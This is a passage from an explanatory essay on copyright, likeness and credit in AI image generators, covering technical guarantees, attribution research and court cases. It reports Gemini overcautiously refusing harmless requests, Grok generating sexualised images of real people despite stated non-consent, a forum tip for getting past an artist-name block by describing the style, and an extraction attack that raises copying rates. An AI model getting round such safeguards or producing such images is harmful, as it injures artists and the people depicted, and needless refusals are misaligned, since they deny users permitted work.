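A more recent method trains the safe model on different material. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a powerful language model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. As the system writes, it mixes the two models' predictions and limits how far the result can stray from the small model, saving unused allowance from easy passages for harder ones. In tests with extracts from 16 copyrighted novels, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the powerful model and the small one, with little loss of fluency. The researchers say the approach could work beyond text,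 but they didn't test it on pictures. An image version would need a safe model whose training data contained no pictures of characters such as Mario, including any that appear in people's holiday photographs.

### Whether copyright works like privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, an older technique that limits how much any one person's data can change a program's output. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright has a different purpose from privacy. A hospital wants a program to reveal nothing about a particular patient, whereas copyright law encourages artists to learn from one another's work. They conclude that tests based on privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others.

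The tests are too strict because they limit a work's influence even where the law permits it. A model may freely copy a painting whose copyright has expired, or take the idea of an adventurous archaeologist from a film. A developer could list expired works as free to use, but there is no comparable list for ideas or for fair uses such as parody.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to fix this by training the safe model on Mickey so that it learns only how to parody him. The real model has to stay close to every safe model at once, including the ones that protect other works. Suppose one of those was trained without Mickey and would produce a given parody of him once in a billion attempts. With k at 10, the real model could produce that parody at most about once in a million attempts, even if the parody were lawful.

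The tests can also be too lenient. Suppose a developer trains a model on the Warhol portraits but never on Goldsmith's photograph. A test that compared this model with one trained without the photograph would find no difference, because neither was trained on it. But the model could still have learned her original composition and lighting from Warhol's versions, and a picture that reproduced them might infringe her copyright.

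Some researchers define infringement by influence. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (Man, Wei and Chen, 2025) treats a model as infringing a work if training on that work makes related outputs much more likely. To estimate this, the researchers train one copy of the model to learn the work and another to forget it, then compare both with the original. On their test collection, the method separated infringing from non-infringing examples fairly well, scoring above 80% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. But the measurement would be the same whether or not the developer had bought a licence. It would also flag a model that had learned a painting only well enough to parody it. Haviv and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, arguing that evidence of memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

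Defenders of the mathematical approach say they never meant to replace copyright law. Vyas and colleagues deliberately left out fair use, which they say makes their definition more cautious. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees with the critics that no formula can capture all of copyright, but calls the claim that anyone proposed one a straw man. Cohen wants conditions that are sufficient to prevent infringement, so a test that is too strict can be improved later, while one that is too lenient doesn't prevent infringement. This is reasonable for a user who mainly worries about being sued, but it doesn't help the cartoonist, whose problem is a test that is too strict.

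The comparison also faces a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, point out that people who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Cohen accepts this. If the model saw the otter photograph and then reproduced it, a calculation about a model that hadn't seen it is no defence. The method can still be useful if it makes such copies rare.

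### Protecting users who were careful

Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users copy its training data exactly. In one proof, the user makes many requests. With k at 10, each answer can reveal up to 10 bits of a picture within the limit, so a user could recover a 100-kilobyte picture, which is 800,000 bits, with 80,000 requests. Google faced a similar objection when it showed short extracts from scanned books, because readers might have pieced whole books together. A US court rejected the objection because Google had limited the number of extracts and blocked some pages.

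Another proof uses a single prompt and relies on the step that scales the probabilities up. Suppose the user asks for a leaping otter, and model A always produces a photograph it has memorised. Model B was not trained on the photograph but has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it by luck. Every other picture has a probability of zero under model A, so only the photograph has any probability left. Scaling up raises that probability from one in a million to 100%. The formula still holds because k rises to about 20 for this prompt, and 2^20 is roughly a million.

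Real models are rarely that certain. If model A returned the photograph 99% of the time and ordinary otters otherwise, the combined model would return it only about once in 10,000 attempts. But Cohen also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model, which suggests that the weakness isn't purely theoretical. When they used a target picture's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt copied the picture 0.40% of the time. Trying repeatedly and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.64%. Prompts written for the attack raised these rates to 8.52% and 77.36%. Cohen cautions that the protection they tested differed from the original method in an important way.

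Cohen's alternative is meant for users who do nothing to cause the copying. It borrows from the clean rooms engineers use to imitate a rival's product legally, where a team works from a description of what the product does and never sees the product itself. Cohen calls a user blameless if she would almost never copy a protected work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A good training method should then guarantee that she almost never copies the work with the real model either.

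Cohen proved that differential privacy can provide this guarantee, provided that no more than one training picture derives from any protected work. The collection could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. The guarantee is roughly:

chance of copying ≤ e^ε × N × β

In this formula, β is the user's chance of copying in the imaginary clean room and N is the number of protected works that the training data draws on. The number ε measures how much any one picture can affect the model, and smaller values mean stronger protection. (The full formula has some small extra terms.)

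Cohen guesses that a conscientious user might get β down to between one in a million and one in a billion. With ε at 5 and N at 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. The limit for a user with a one-in-a-billion chance is about 3%, which many businesses would find too high. For a user with a one-in-a-million chance, the formula gives no protection. Cohen says the result is mostly of theoretical interest and would be most practical with tens of thousands of training items. He calls it "hopeless" to build a collection large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch.

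A developer could instead train an existing model further on a small, carefully checked collection. But the guarantee covers only what the extra training adds, and the existing model may already draw Mario for anyone who asks for a video game plumber. Under the definition, a user who innocently made that request would even be blameworthy, because she would have got Mario without the extra training too.

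Nobody, including the user, can check whether a particular user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they have seen, only a strong belief that they do so every day. Research on unconscious plagiarism gives reason to doubt that they always succeed. Cohen's proposal for who should pay avoids this problem. The model's provider would pay whenever the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could determine by examining the data instead of reconstructing what the user was thinking.

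### Testing what comes out

A developer can also count how often a model draws the wrong picture, without examining how it came to draw it. Alkhatib and colleagues argue for this in a paper about removing unwanted material from models. They distrust comparisons of models' weights because a small change in the weights can greatly alter what a model does. When they changed the weights of five image classifiers by at most 2%, the classifiers' top answers changed for 24% to 99% of test pictures.

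Their guarantee sets a minimum rate of acceptable results for ordinary requests and a minimum rate at which the system must withhold the unwanted material. A developer might promise, for example, that at least 95% of people who ask for an original character get a usable picture and at least 99% of prompts aimed at Mario fail to produce him. The first minimum limits over-blocking, which near access-freeness does not measure. The developer may use filters, further training or any other method, as long as the tests confirm both rates. Outsiders can repeat the tests if they have suitable prompts and a way to grade the results.

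The grader's only input is still the picture. It can count recognisable Marios but can't determine which are lawful, so a parodist's request would normally count as one the system should block. The guarantee also depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader missed half of the Marios, the true rate could be twice the rate measured in tests.

Very low failure rates take a great deal of testing to establish. Suppose a developer tries 3,000 prompts and finds no unwanted characters. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

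0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% is still possible, and would mean 1,000 unwanted characters in a million pictures, or 10,000 a day for a service that makes ten million pictures a day. As a rule of thumb, a test with no failures rules out rates above three divided by the number of trials. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million pictures with no failures, and a person or a program would have to check them all.

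These figures hold only if future prompts resemble the ones in the test. Suppose 1% of the test prompts ask for a video game plumber, a tenth of those produce Mario, and no other prompts fail. The overall failure rate is 0.1%. If a new film raises the share of plumber prompts to 5%, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, although the generator hasn't changed. The average also hides the risk to individual users, because anyone who asks for a video game plumber has a 10% chance of getting Mario.

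Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, especially when people deliberately search for prompts that fail, but they think statisticians' methods for handling changes in the data make it manageable. Those methods generally require an estimate of how large the change will be, which is easier to make for a gradual shift in fashion than for attempts to get round the safeguards. A company could also draw a fresh random sample of real requests every week and repeat the test whenever it updates the model. It could then estimate how often its ordinary customers currently get Mario, but because one failing prompt is enough for someone deliberately searching, that rate wouldn't show how likely such a person is to succeed.

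## Norms that copyright does not cover: style, likeness and credit

Artists expect one another not to imitate an illustrator's style too closely, to ask before using a real person's face, and to acknowledge work they relied on heavily. Copyright does little to enforce these expectations, although other laws support some of them. Testers can't count pictures that imitate a style too closely the way they can count pictures of Mario, because people agree on what Mario looks like but illustrators disagree about how close is too close.

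### Why artists object to a machine that copies a colleague

Copyright leaves styles mostly free. If the first painter to use small dots had owned the technique, every later pointillist would have needed permission. Artists benefit from this freedom because nearly all of them learn by imitating people they admire. But they expect a learner to move on and mix in other influences, and they look down on anyone who makes a living by copying one colleague's style.

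Few people learn to imitate another artist's style closely, partly because it takes years of practice. In 2022 Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, learned that someone had used an image generator to imitate hers in a day. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and Ogbogu Kalu, the engineering student in Canada who was responsible. Kalu had trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. He then put the model online, where anyone could get her style by typing her name in the prompt. Kalu hadn't known her work before he started, and was helping another user whose own attempt to imitate it had gone badly.

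Mengert said she would have refused if he had asked. She couldn't have given permission for all 32 pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney owned some of them. The use of her name bothered her most. She thought the model reproduced her brush textures and colours but not the expressive characters that get her hired, so people were seeing her name on pictures she didn't recognise as her own.

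Kalu had used her name partly to follow a different norm, that of giving credit. He told Baio that he hadn't wanted to train on a single artist and hide her influence. When he heard how she felt, he renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. This weakened the unwanted association but made it less obvious whose pictures the model had learned from, and people could still use it to make the same images. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III.

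Kalu thought the training was fair use and pointed out that nobody can copyright a style. He may be right, but an expert quoted by GZERO Media called the fair use question "very much open", because a model optimised and marketed to imitate one artist could do much more harm to that artist's market.

Artists also worry about what other people will make in their style. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen had already seen the far right rewrite the text of one of her comics, in lettering she found convincingly like her own. In *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (Andersen, 2022), she complains that AI reduced her life's work to an algorithm. A distinctive style works a little like a signature, so someone who can reproduce it can make a cartoonist seem to hold opinions she finds repellent.

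### The Studio Ghibli pictures

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it could transform existing images. The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes how users promptly turned selfies, family photographs and memes into scenes that looked like films by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Ghibli had no say in any of these images. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture, and the White House posted one of a crying woman whom immigration officers had arrested.

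Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI largely encouraged the trend and said that allowing "broader studio styles" had led to some delightful fan creations. One defense of allowing studio styles but refusing those of living artists is that a studio's style is the work of many people, so imitating it is less likely to take commissions from any one of them. But a prompt naming Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's best-known director, describes much the same picture as one naming his studio, and Creative Bloq pointed out that the generator should in theory refuse the first and accept the second.

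Blocking an artist's name doesn't stop a generator from imitating the artist's style either. In the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, users discuss a request for a picture in the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer. One user explains that the generator will refuse his name and recommends describing the photograph instead, with golden-orange sunlight filtering through a dusty haze. Leaving out the name at least gives Webb some distance from the result, which is what Mengert most wanted, but Webb would still lose any client who was satisfied with the imitation.

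OpenAI first announced that it would refuse requests for a living artist's style when it introduced DALL·E 3 in 2023. It has probably kept the rule, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards built on the same foundations as those of the previous version. Midjourney has been much more permissive. It has long accepted artists' names in prompts, and in 2024 it added a feature that copies the look of any picture a user supplies. A developer's policy on names has almost no effect on models that people can download and train themselves, as Kalu did.

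### Consent to the use of a face

Photographers normally ask a sitter to sign a release before selling the portrait to an advertiser, but political cartoonists draw the prime minister without asking permission. American rights of publicity, which vary by state, are roughly similar in that they mainly stop businesses from using someone's name or face to sell things, and leave room for news and satire. England has no general right of this kind, although the singer Rihanna won a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because buyers might have thought she had approved it.

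Early generators protected most private people by accident, because they couldn't depict them. Stable Diffusion couldn't draw Baio in 2022 because its training data included too few photographs of him. He then trained it on 30 photographs of himself for about 40 cents and got convincing portraits of himself as a Viking and a Greek statue. He predicted that people would do the same to former partners and colleagues. Generators that edit photographs have since made this training unnecessary.

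The worst known case involved Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began turning ordinary photographs of other people, including children, into sexualised images and posting them. A study by the research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to The Decoder. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

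Developers already knew how to prevent most of this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that Grok's image tool, unlike competing products from OpenAI and Google, appeared to have no safeguards against making intimate pictures. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

On 2 January a statement from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). Later that month X blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts and announced further limits in places where such content is illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their bans on Grok in response. But in mid and late January nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to The Independent. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the reporters said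 that the person in the photograph had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The failure therefore had little to do with unstated norms, since the reporters had stated the lack of consent.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. In October it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began considering whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by early December. X was supposed to assess such risks itself, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk.

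The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users. Both states say the companies misled consumers about safety, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The Musk subsidiary that makes Grok replied that it had acted promptly against "bad actors" and that the authorities should prosecute them. This is close to Midjourney's argument that the user is responsible. These users did act deliberately, but that doesn't explain why Grok's maker made it so easy for them.

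European lawmakers have also placed a duty on developers. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both apps designed for that purpose and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The law's suggested safeguards include refusal training and content filters, according to ComplexDiscovery. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for making such images were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect.

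An image generator can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it consented to an alteration, just as it can't determine whether a picture of Yoda will end up on a mug. But a developer can block all sexual alterations of photographs of real people, because so few users have a legitimate reason to request them. Blocking all images of real people's faces would be too strict, because it would stop a satirist from drawing a politician or a family from restoring a photograph of a grandmother, and neither needs anyone's permission.

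### Why a generator can't say whom to credit

Illustrators commonly credit a photographer whose picture they worked from. In many countries authors also have a legal right to be named on their work, though the United States grants this right only for a narrow group of works, such as paintings and small signed editions. Neither the custom nor the law requires an artist to list every picture that influenced her, but she owes a credit when she relied closely on something, and she usually knows when she has done so.

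An image model's developer normally doesn't know how much each training picture influenced a given output, since every picture contributed a little to the weights. Researchers who study attribution ask how a generated picture would have differed if the model had never trained on a particular photograph. The direct way to find out is to remove the photograph and train the model again, but doing this for each of two billion training pictures would mean training two billion new models.

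Most methods therefore estimate the answer. Training on a picture changes the model's weights in a certain direction, and researchers can compare that change with the one the generated picture would cause. In a model with just two weights, a generated picture of an otter might change them by (2, 1). If a wildlife photograph changed them by (3, 1), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results would give 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the photograph probably helped. A picture of a tapestry that changed them by (−1, 2) would score 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Real models have billions of weights, and practical methods add corrections. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) surveys this work, including methods that follow a model's noise removal step by step.

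These estimates used to be too slow to make for every picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, used a slow method to build a searchable index of training pictures, then used the index to find influential ones for Stable Diffusion in a few seconds. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, cut the time to milliseconds, less than the model needs to make the picture, while keeping most of the accuracy of their slower method. But they tested it on standard research collections that are tiny compared with two billion pictures. Researchers can check the estimates for a small model by retraining it without the supposedly influential pictures and seeing whether its output changes, but doing that repeatedly with a large commercial model is too expensive.

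A method can also list training pictures separately for a picture's subject, style and background. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does this for a watercolour of Eevee, a Pokémon character, in a bamboo forest. A generator might one day use such lists to credit a watercolourist for the style and a photographer for the bamboo.

Even a perfect list of the training pictures that influenced an image would often fail to credit the right people. If a model learned Spider-Man from holiday photographs of people in costume, the list would credit the photographers and not Marvel. If a stock photograph appeared on hundreds of websites without a credit, the list would include the picture but not the photographer's name. And if the hundred most influential pictures accounted for 1% of the total influence, crediting them would omit the sources of the other 99%.

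Tracing which training pictures influenced an image is even harder for outsiders, who rarely have access to the model. They can look for similar training pictures if the developer has published the collection, but *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that such comparisons often perform poorly because they ignore how the model behaves. A generated sunset may look like a training picture that had little influence on it. The paper proposes comparing small patches of the pictures instead, and describes attribution without access to the model as an open challenge.

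Near-copies are much easier to credit. A developer could search its training data for anything almost identical to a finished picture, and would probably have found the photograph of Paul McCartney that one user published by mistake. A system can also record any pictures it consults while working. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web live, and it could list those sources. So a generator could give credit when its result closely follows one picture, which is when an artist would most expect it, without tracing everything the model learned.

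### Which norms a program can check

A program can match an artist's name in a prompt or recognise a well-known face. In the Sony AI tests, descriptions of celebrities produced far fewer recognisable results than descriptions of logos. Characters such as Mario are also easy to recognise, but they are a difficult case because so many uses of them are lawful or welcome. Sexual images of real people are the simplest case, because a program can detect most of them and few people dispute the rule.

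Style is harder than copyright because there is no agreed line for a program to approximate. Courts have decided many cases about substantial similarity, which give developers examples of both infringing and non-infringing work. But courts have had little reason to decide how closely one artist may follow another's style, since the law generally permits it. Suppose a program scored the resemblance between two styles from 0 to 100. A limit of 90 might miss Kalu's model, whose pictures Mengert herself didn't think looked like hers, but lowering it to 60 might block the work of dozens of human illustrators who have drawn for the same studios and picked up the same conventions.

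Developers can avoid this judgement by following a simpler rule, such as refusing prompts that name artists or leaving the work of anyone who objects out of the training data. Outsiders can check whether a generator accepts an artist's name, and an auditor can check whether the training data contains the artist's pictures. These rules don't stop imitation, but they would have addressed two of Mengert's complaints, that nobody asked her and that her name was on the tool.

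### Google's hidden rule about diversity

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers of the Second World War with pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. It also changed the race of America's founders. Within weeks of launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. It began to restore that ability in August.

Google had been trying to follow a reasonable norm. An image generator asked for a doctor may return one white man after another, for much the same reason that it returns Mario when asked for a video game plumber. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system apparently produced this range partly by adding hidden words to users' prompts. Gemini had also become overcautious and refused some harmless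 requests.

The prompts for soldiers didn't mention race, but the date and country made it fairly obvious. A hidden rule about copyright could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer instructed a language model to invent a new character whenever a prompt didn't name one. That would help someone who typed "videogame, plumber". But a teacher who asked for "the mouse from the 1928 steamboat cartoon" would get an invented mouse, even though she clearly wanted a particular one and anyone in the United States may now draw the 1928 version.

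## How courts and regulators divide responsibility for an infringing picture

EU law now requires developers to take reasonable precautions against sexual images of real people, but the law on generated pictures of Mario is much less clear. If a plumbing firm prints such a picture on a leaflet, Nintendo can sue the firm. Nintendo may prefer to sue the developer, which has more money and can fix the problem for all users. It could argue that the model is itself an illegal copy of Mario, that the developer made the picture, or that the developer should have prevented it.

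### Whether the model is itself a copy

A filter can keep Mario out of the pictures users receive, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If those weights count as a copy of him, a developer could infringe by distributing the model even if no user ever asked for a picture of him.

Getty Images made a related argument against Stability AI in London. By the end of the trial, it had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that anyone trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about infringing pictures because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was about importing. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work.

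Under the statutory definition quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion meets this definition because its makers copied Getty's photographs to train it, and doing so in Britain without permission would have been illegal. On this reading, the model can be an infringing copy even if its finished weights contain no photographs.

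The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this in November 2025. She held that an article must contain a copy of the work at some point to be an infringing copy. She relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a games console's memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held a copied game. The training pictures alter a model's weights, but she found that the weights hold only the patterns the model has learned, so the model is not an infringing copy.

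Getty did win some of the arguments. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* notes that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge also found that Stability had imported the model by offering it for download in the UK, where people downloaded it. If the model had been an infringing copy, she would have found that Stability had reason to know this, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared. Stability may therefore have few defences left if a higher court decides that an infringing copy need not contain the work.

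In December 2025, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, let Getty appeal on all its grounds. She said the appeal raised a pure point of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, and that might affect other software as well as AI models. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The appeal can't establish whether training in Britain would infringe copyright, or whether Stability was liable for particular pictures, because Getty abandoned those claims. Smith had the court's order record this so that nobody could later say a court had decided them.

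A German court reached a very different result a week after Smith's main ruling. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT returned large parts of them when asked for the words. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. The lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights, but the court still counted this as copying because a simple request could bring them out. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works in order to analyse them, doesn't cover keeping the works inside the model. The decision was open to appeal.

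The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs, whereas GEMA did claim this about the lyrics and could show ChatGPT reproducing them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Carlini and colleagues, reports 109 near-copies of training pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion. The owner of one of those pictures could bring a stronger case in London than Getty did, but would still have to overcome Smith's statement that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

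Neither court had to consider a character. Lyrics are a fixed series of words, so judges can compare a model's output with its training data, but a model can draw Mario without having memorised any one picture of him. The US Copyright Office suggested in its 2025 report on training that a model's weights may count as a copy if they have retained a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. If Nintendo relied on this test, a court would have to decide what it means for weights to retain a character's appearance.

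An American court may eventually answer this in a case that the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought against Stability, Midjourney and two other companies. In 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has since postponed until 29 September 2027 a hearing that could decide parts of the case without a trial.

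### Who makes the picture

Getty had more success with its trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted Getty or iStock watermark, which they had learned from stock photographs. Under trade mark law, the question was whether Stability was using Getty's mark in the course of its business. Stability argued that the user was in control and that it had only supplied a tool. Midjourney now makes a similar argument against Disney.

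Stability's barrister told the court that the user was completely in control, but later accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement. The judge relied on evidence from a computer scientist, Professor Farid, who compared Stable Diffusion with Photoshop. Someone painting in Photoshop has complete control because she places every pixel. With Stable Diffusion, she controls the prompt and gains more control by making it more detailed, but she doesn't choose the training pictures or the filters, and at some point she has to press a button and accept the result.

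European courts had excused several companies whose services other people used to infringe trade marks. Google sold advertisers the right to appear beside searches for a brand name, eBay displayed sellers' listings, and Amazon stored a seller's perfume. In each case, judges held that the customer, not the company, was using the mark. Smith thought Stability had done more, because it had trained the later versions of the model itself and chosen their training data. It hadn't trained the earliest versions, but it took responsibility for them and their data when it offered them through its own website.

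The case was easy in one respect because both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark, which spoils the picture. According to High Court of Justice records, Stability also pointed to users who deliberately make pornographic or violent images, whom Getty itself had held responsible for what they made. Smith replied that a watermark can appear even when the user has done nothing to seek it, and that people who get one by accident are unlikely to feel responsible for it. The designer who asks for a superhero fight scene and receives Spider-Man is in much the same position. The reasoning about watermarks helps Disney less with a user who types "Yoda", because that user asked for the character.

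Smith was also unimpressed by Stability's terms of use, which made users wholly responsible for their pictures. Reading and remembering the terms would not give a user control over the watermarks. But she found that Stability had less control over people who downloaded the model than over people who used it on Stability's website, since those who download it can change the code and train the model further.

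This was still a trade mark decision, and it depended partly on what consumers would think a watermark meant. In copyright law, responsibility depends on who made the copy, regardless of what consumers believe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) adds that the infringement was limited to early models and that the court had no evidence of how many watermarks appeared in real use. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal, and Stability has retired all the models involved.

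In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that a website operator had infringed the rights to copy and adapt Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The company that held the Chinese licence had sued the operator, whose website let paying members generate pictures. When someone asked for Ultraman, the site produced pictures of him, sometimes with features from other characters. The operator used a model that another company had trained, so the court declined to order it to delete Ultraman from any training data, but still held it responsible for the pictures. The operator had to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the licence holder had asked for.

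Another court, in Hangzhou, heard a case about a platform where users trained small add-on models, much as Ogbogu Kalu did with Hollie Mengert's illustrations. Some users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained a model on them and shared it with other users. The judges found that these users had infringed copyright and that the platform had helped them. They reasoned that the platform should have noticed the infringement because Ultraman is famous and the models were on display. A higher court upheld the decision and the damages of 30,000 yuan at the end of 2024.

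These two cases suggest a sensible way to divide responsibility, based on who supplied the character's likeness. In Hangzhou, the users supplied the character, so the court treated the platform as a helper. In Guangzhou, the user supplied only a name, and the service provided everything that made the picture look like Ultraman. The Guangzhou decision goes further than Smith's finding about watermarks because it held the operator liable even though the user had asked for the character.

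The Munich court took a similar view of the song lyrics. It held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models, and the prompts were too simple to make the user the author of the result. In 2026 the same court treated the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content. Techdirt explains that Google's system had invented accusations against two publishers by confusing them with other companies. The case did not involve copyright, but it shows German judges rejecting the idea that a company merely passes on what its system writes.

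American courts may be more sympathetic to developers. They generally hold someone directly liable only if that person's own deliberate act caused the copy, which lawyers call volitional conduct. In 2008 a federal appeals court decided that when a cable company's customers pressed a button at home to record programmes on the company's machines, the customers made the recordings. A developer can similarly argue that a user who types a prompt makes the resulting picture. That argument is stronger when the user types "Yoda" than when the user asks for a superhero fight scene.

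### The Gemini opinion

The EU's highest court is considering its first case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. In one example, a user asked for a summary of an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini can search the web before it answers, so it may have retrieved the article then rather than drawn on its training data. The case concerns text and a special right that EU law gives to press publishers.

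On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion. The court often follows such advice but doesn't have to, and its judgment will come later. According to the court's summary of his reasoning, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), anyone may repeat facts, but a chatbot may infringe if it gets round a paywall or similar barrier to reach an article, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, asks whether Like Company's own claim would pass this test.

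In Szpunar's view, a chatbot's provider is liable for an infringing answer if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. That would make the quality of a developer's safeguards part of the legal test. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presents the opinion as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles.

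If the court agreed and later applied the same approach to pictures, it would have to decide what counts as effective. Amazon's Titan refused about 80% of the Sony AI prompts that named a protected subject, but a third of the pictures it did return contained recognisable protected material. A judge might find these refusals credible when a user asks for Mario by name, but inadequate when he appears by accident.

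Szpunar also thought that EU law generally allows developers to train on protected works, under the text and data mining exception. He gave this only as a secondary view, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) warned that he might refine his views on such hypothetical questions in future cases. At the earlier hearing, a judge had pressed Google about memorised text. According to Courthouse News reporter Hong, Google's lawyer accepted that a statistical system can't completely rule out memorised text, but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced particular articles.

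### Whether the provider has to prevent it

If a court decides that the user made the picture, a developer may still be liable for helping. The US Supreme Court made this harder to prove in March 2026. A jury had awarded record companies a billion dollars because the internet provider Cox kept serving customers whom the companies had repeatedly reported for sharing music illegally. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that knowing about customers' infringement and continuing to serve them isn't enough for contributory liability. The provider must have intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can show this by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

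Few judges would call an image generator tailored to infringement, because it has so many lawful uses. They could more plausibly find that a developer encouraged infringement, especially if it advertised famous characters. Safeguards could matter to that finding. In its 2005 decision against the file-sharing company Grokster, the Supreme Court treated the company's failure to develop filters as further evidence of its intent, but said a missing filter would not be enough by itself. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's narrow rule would leave internet providers with little reason to act on complaints.

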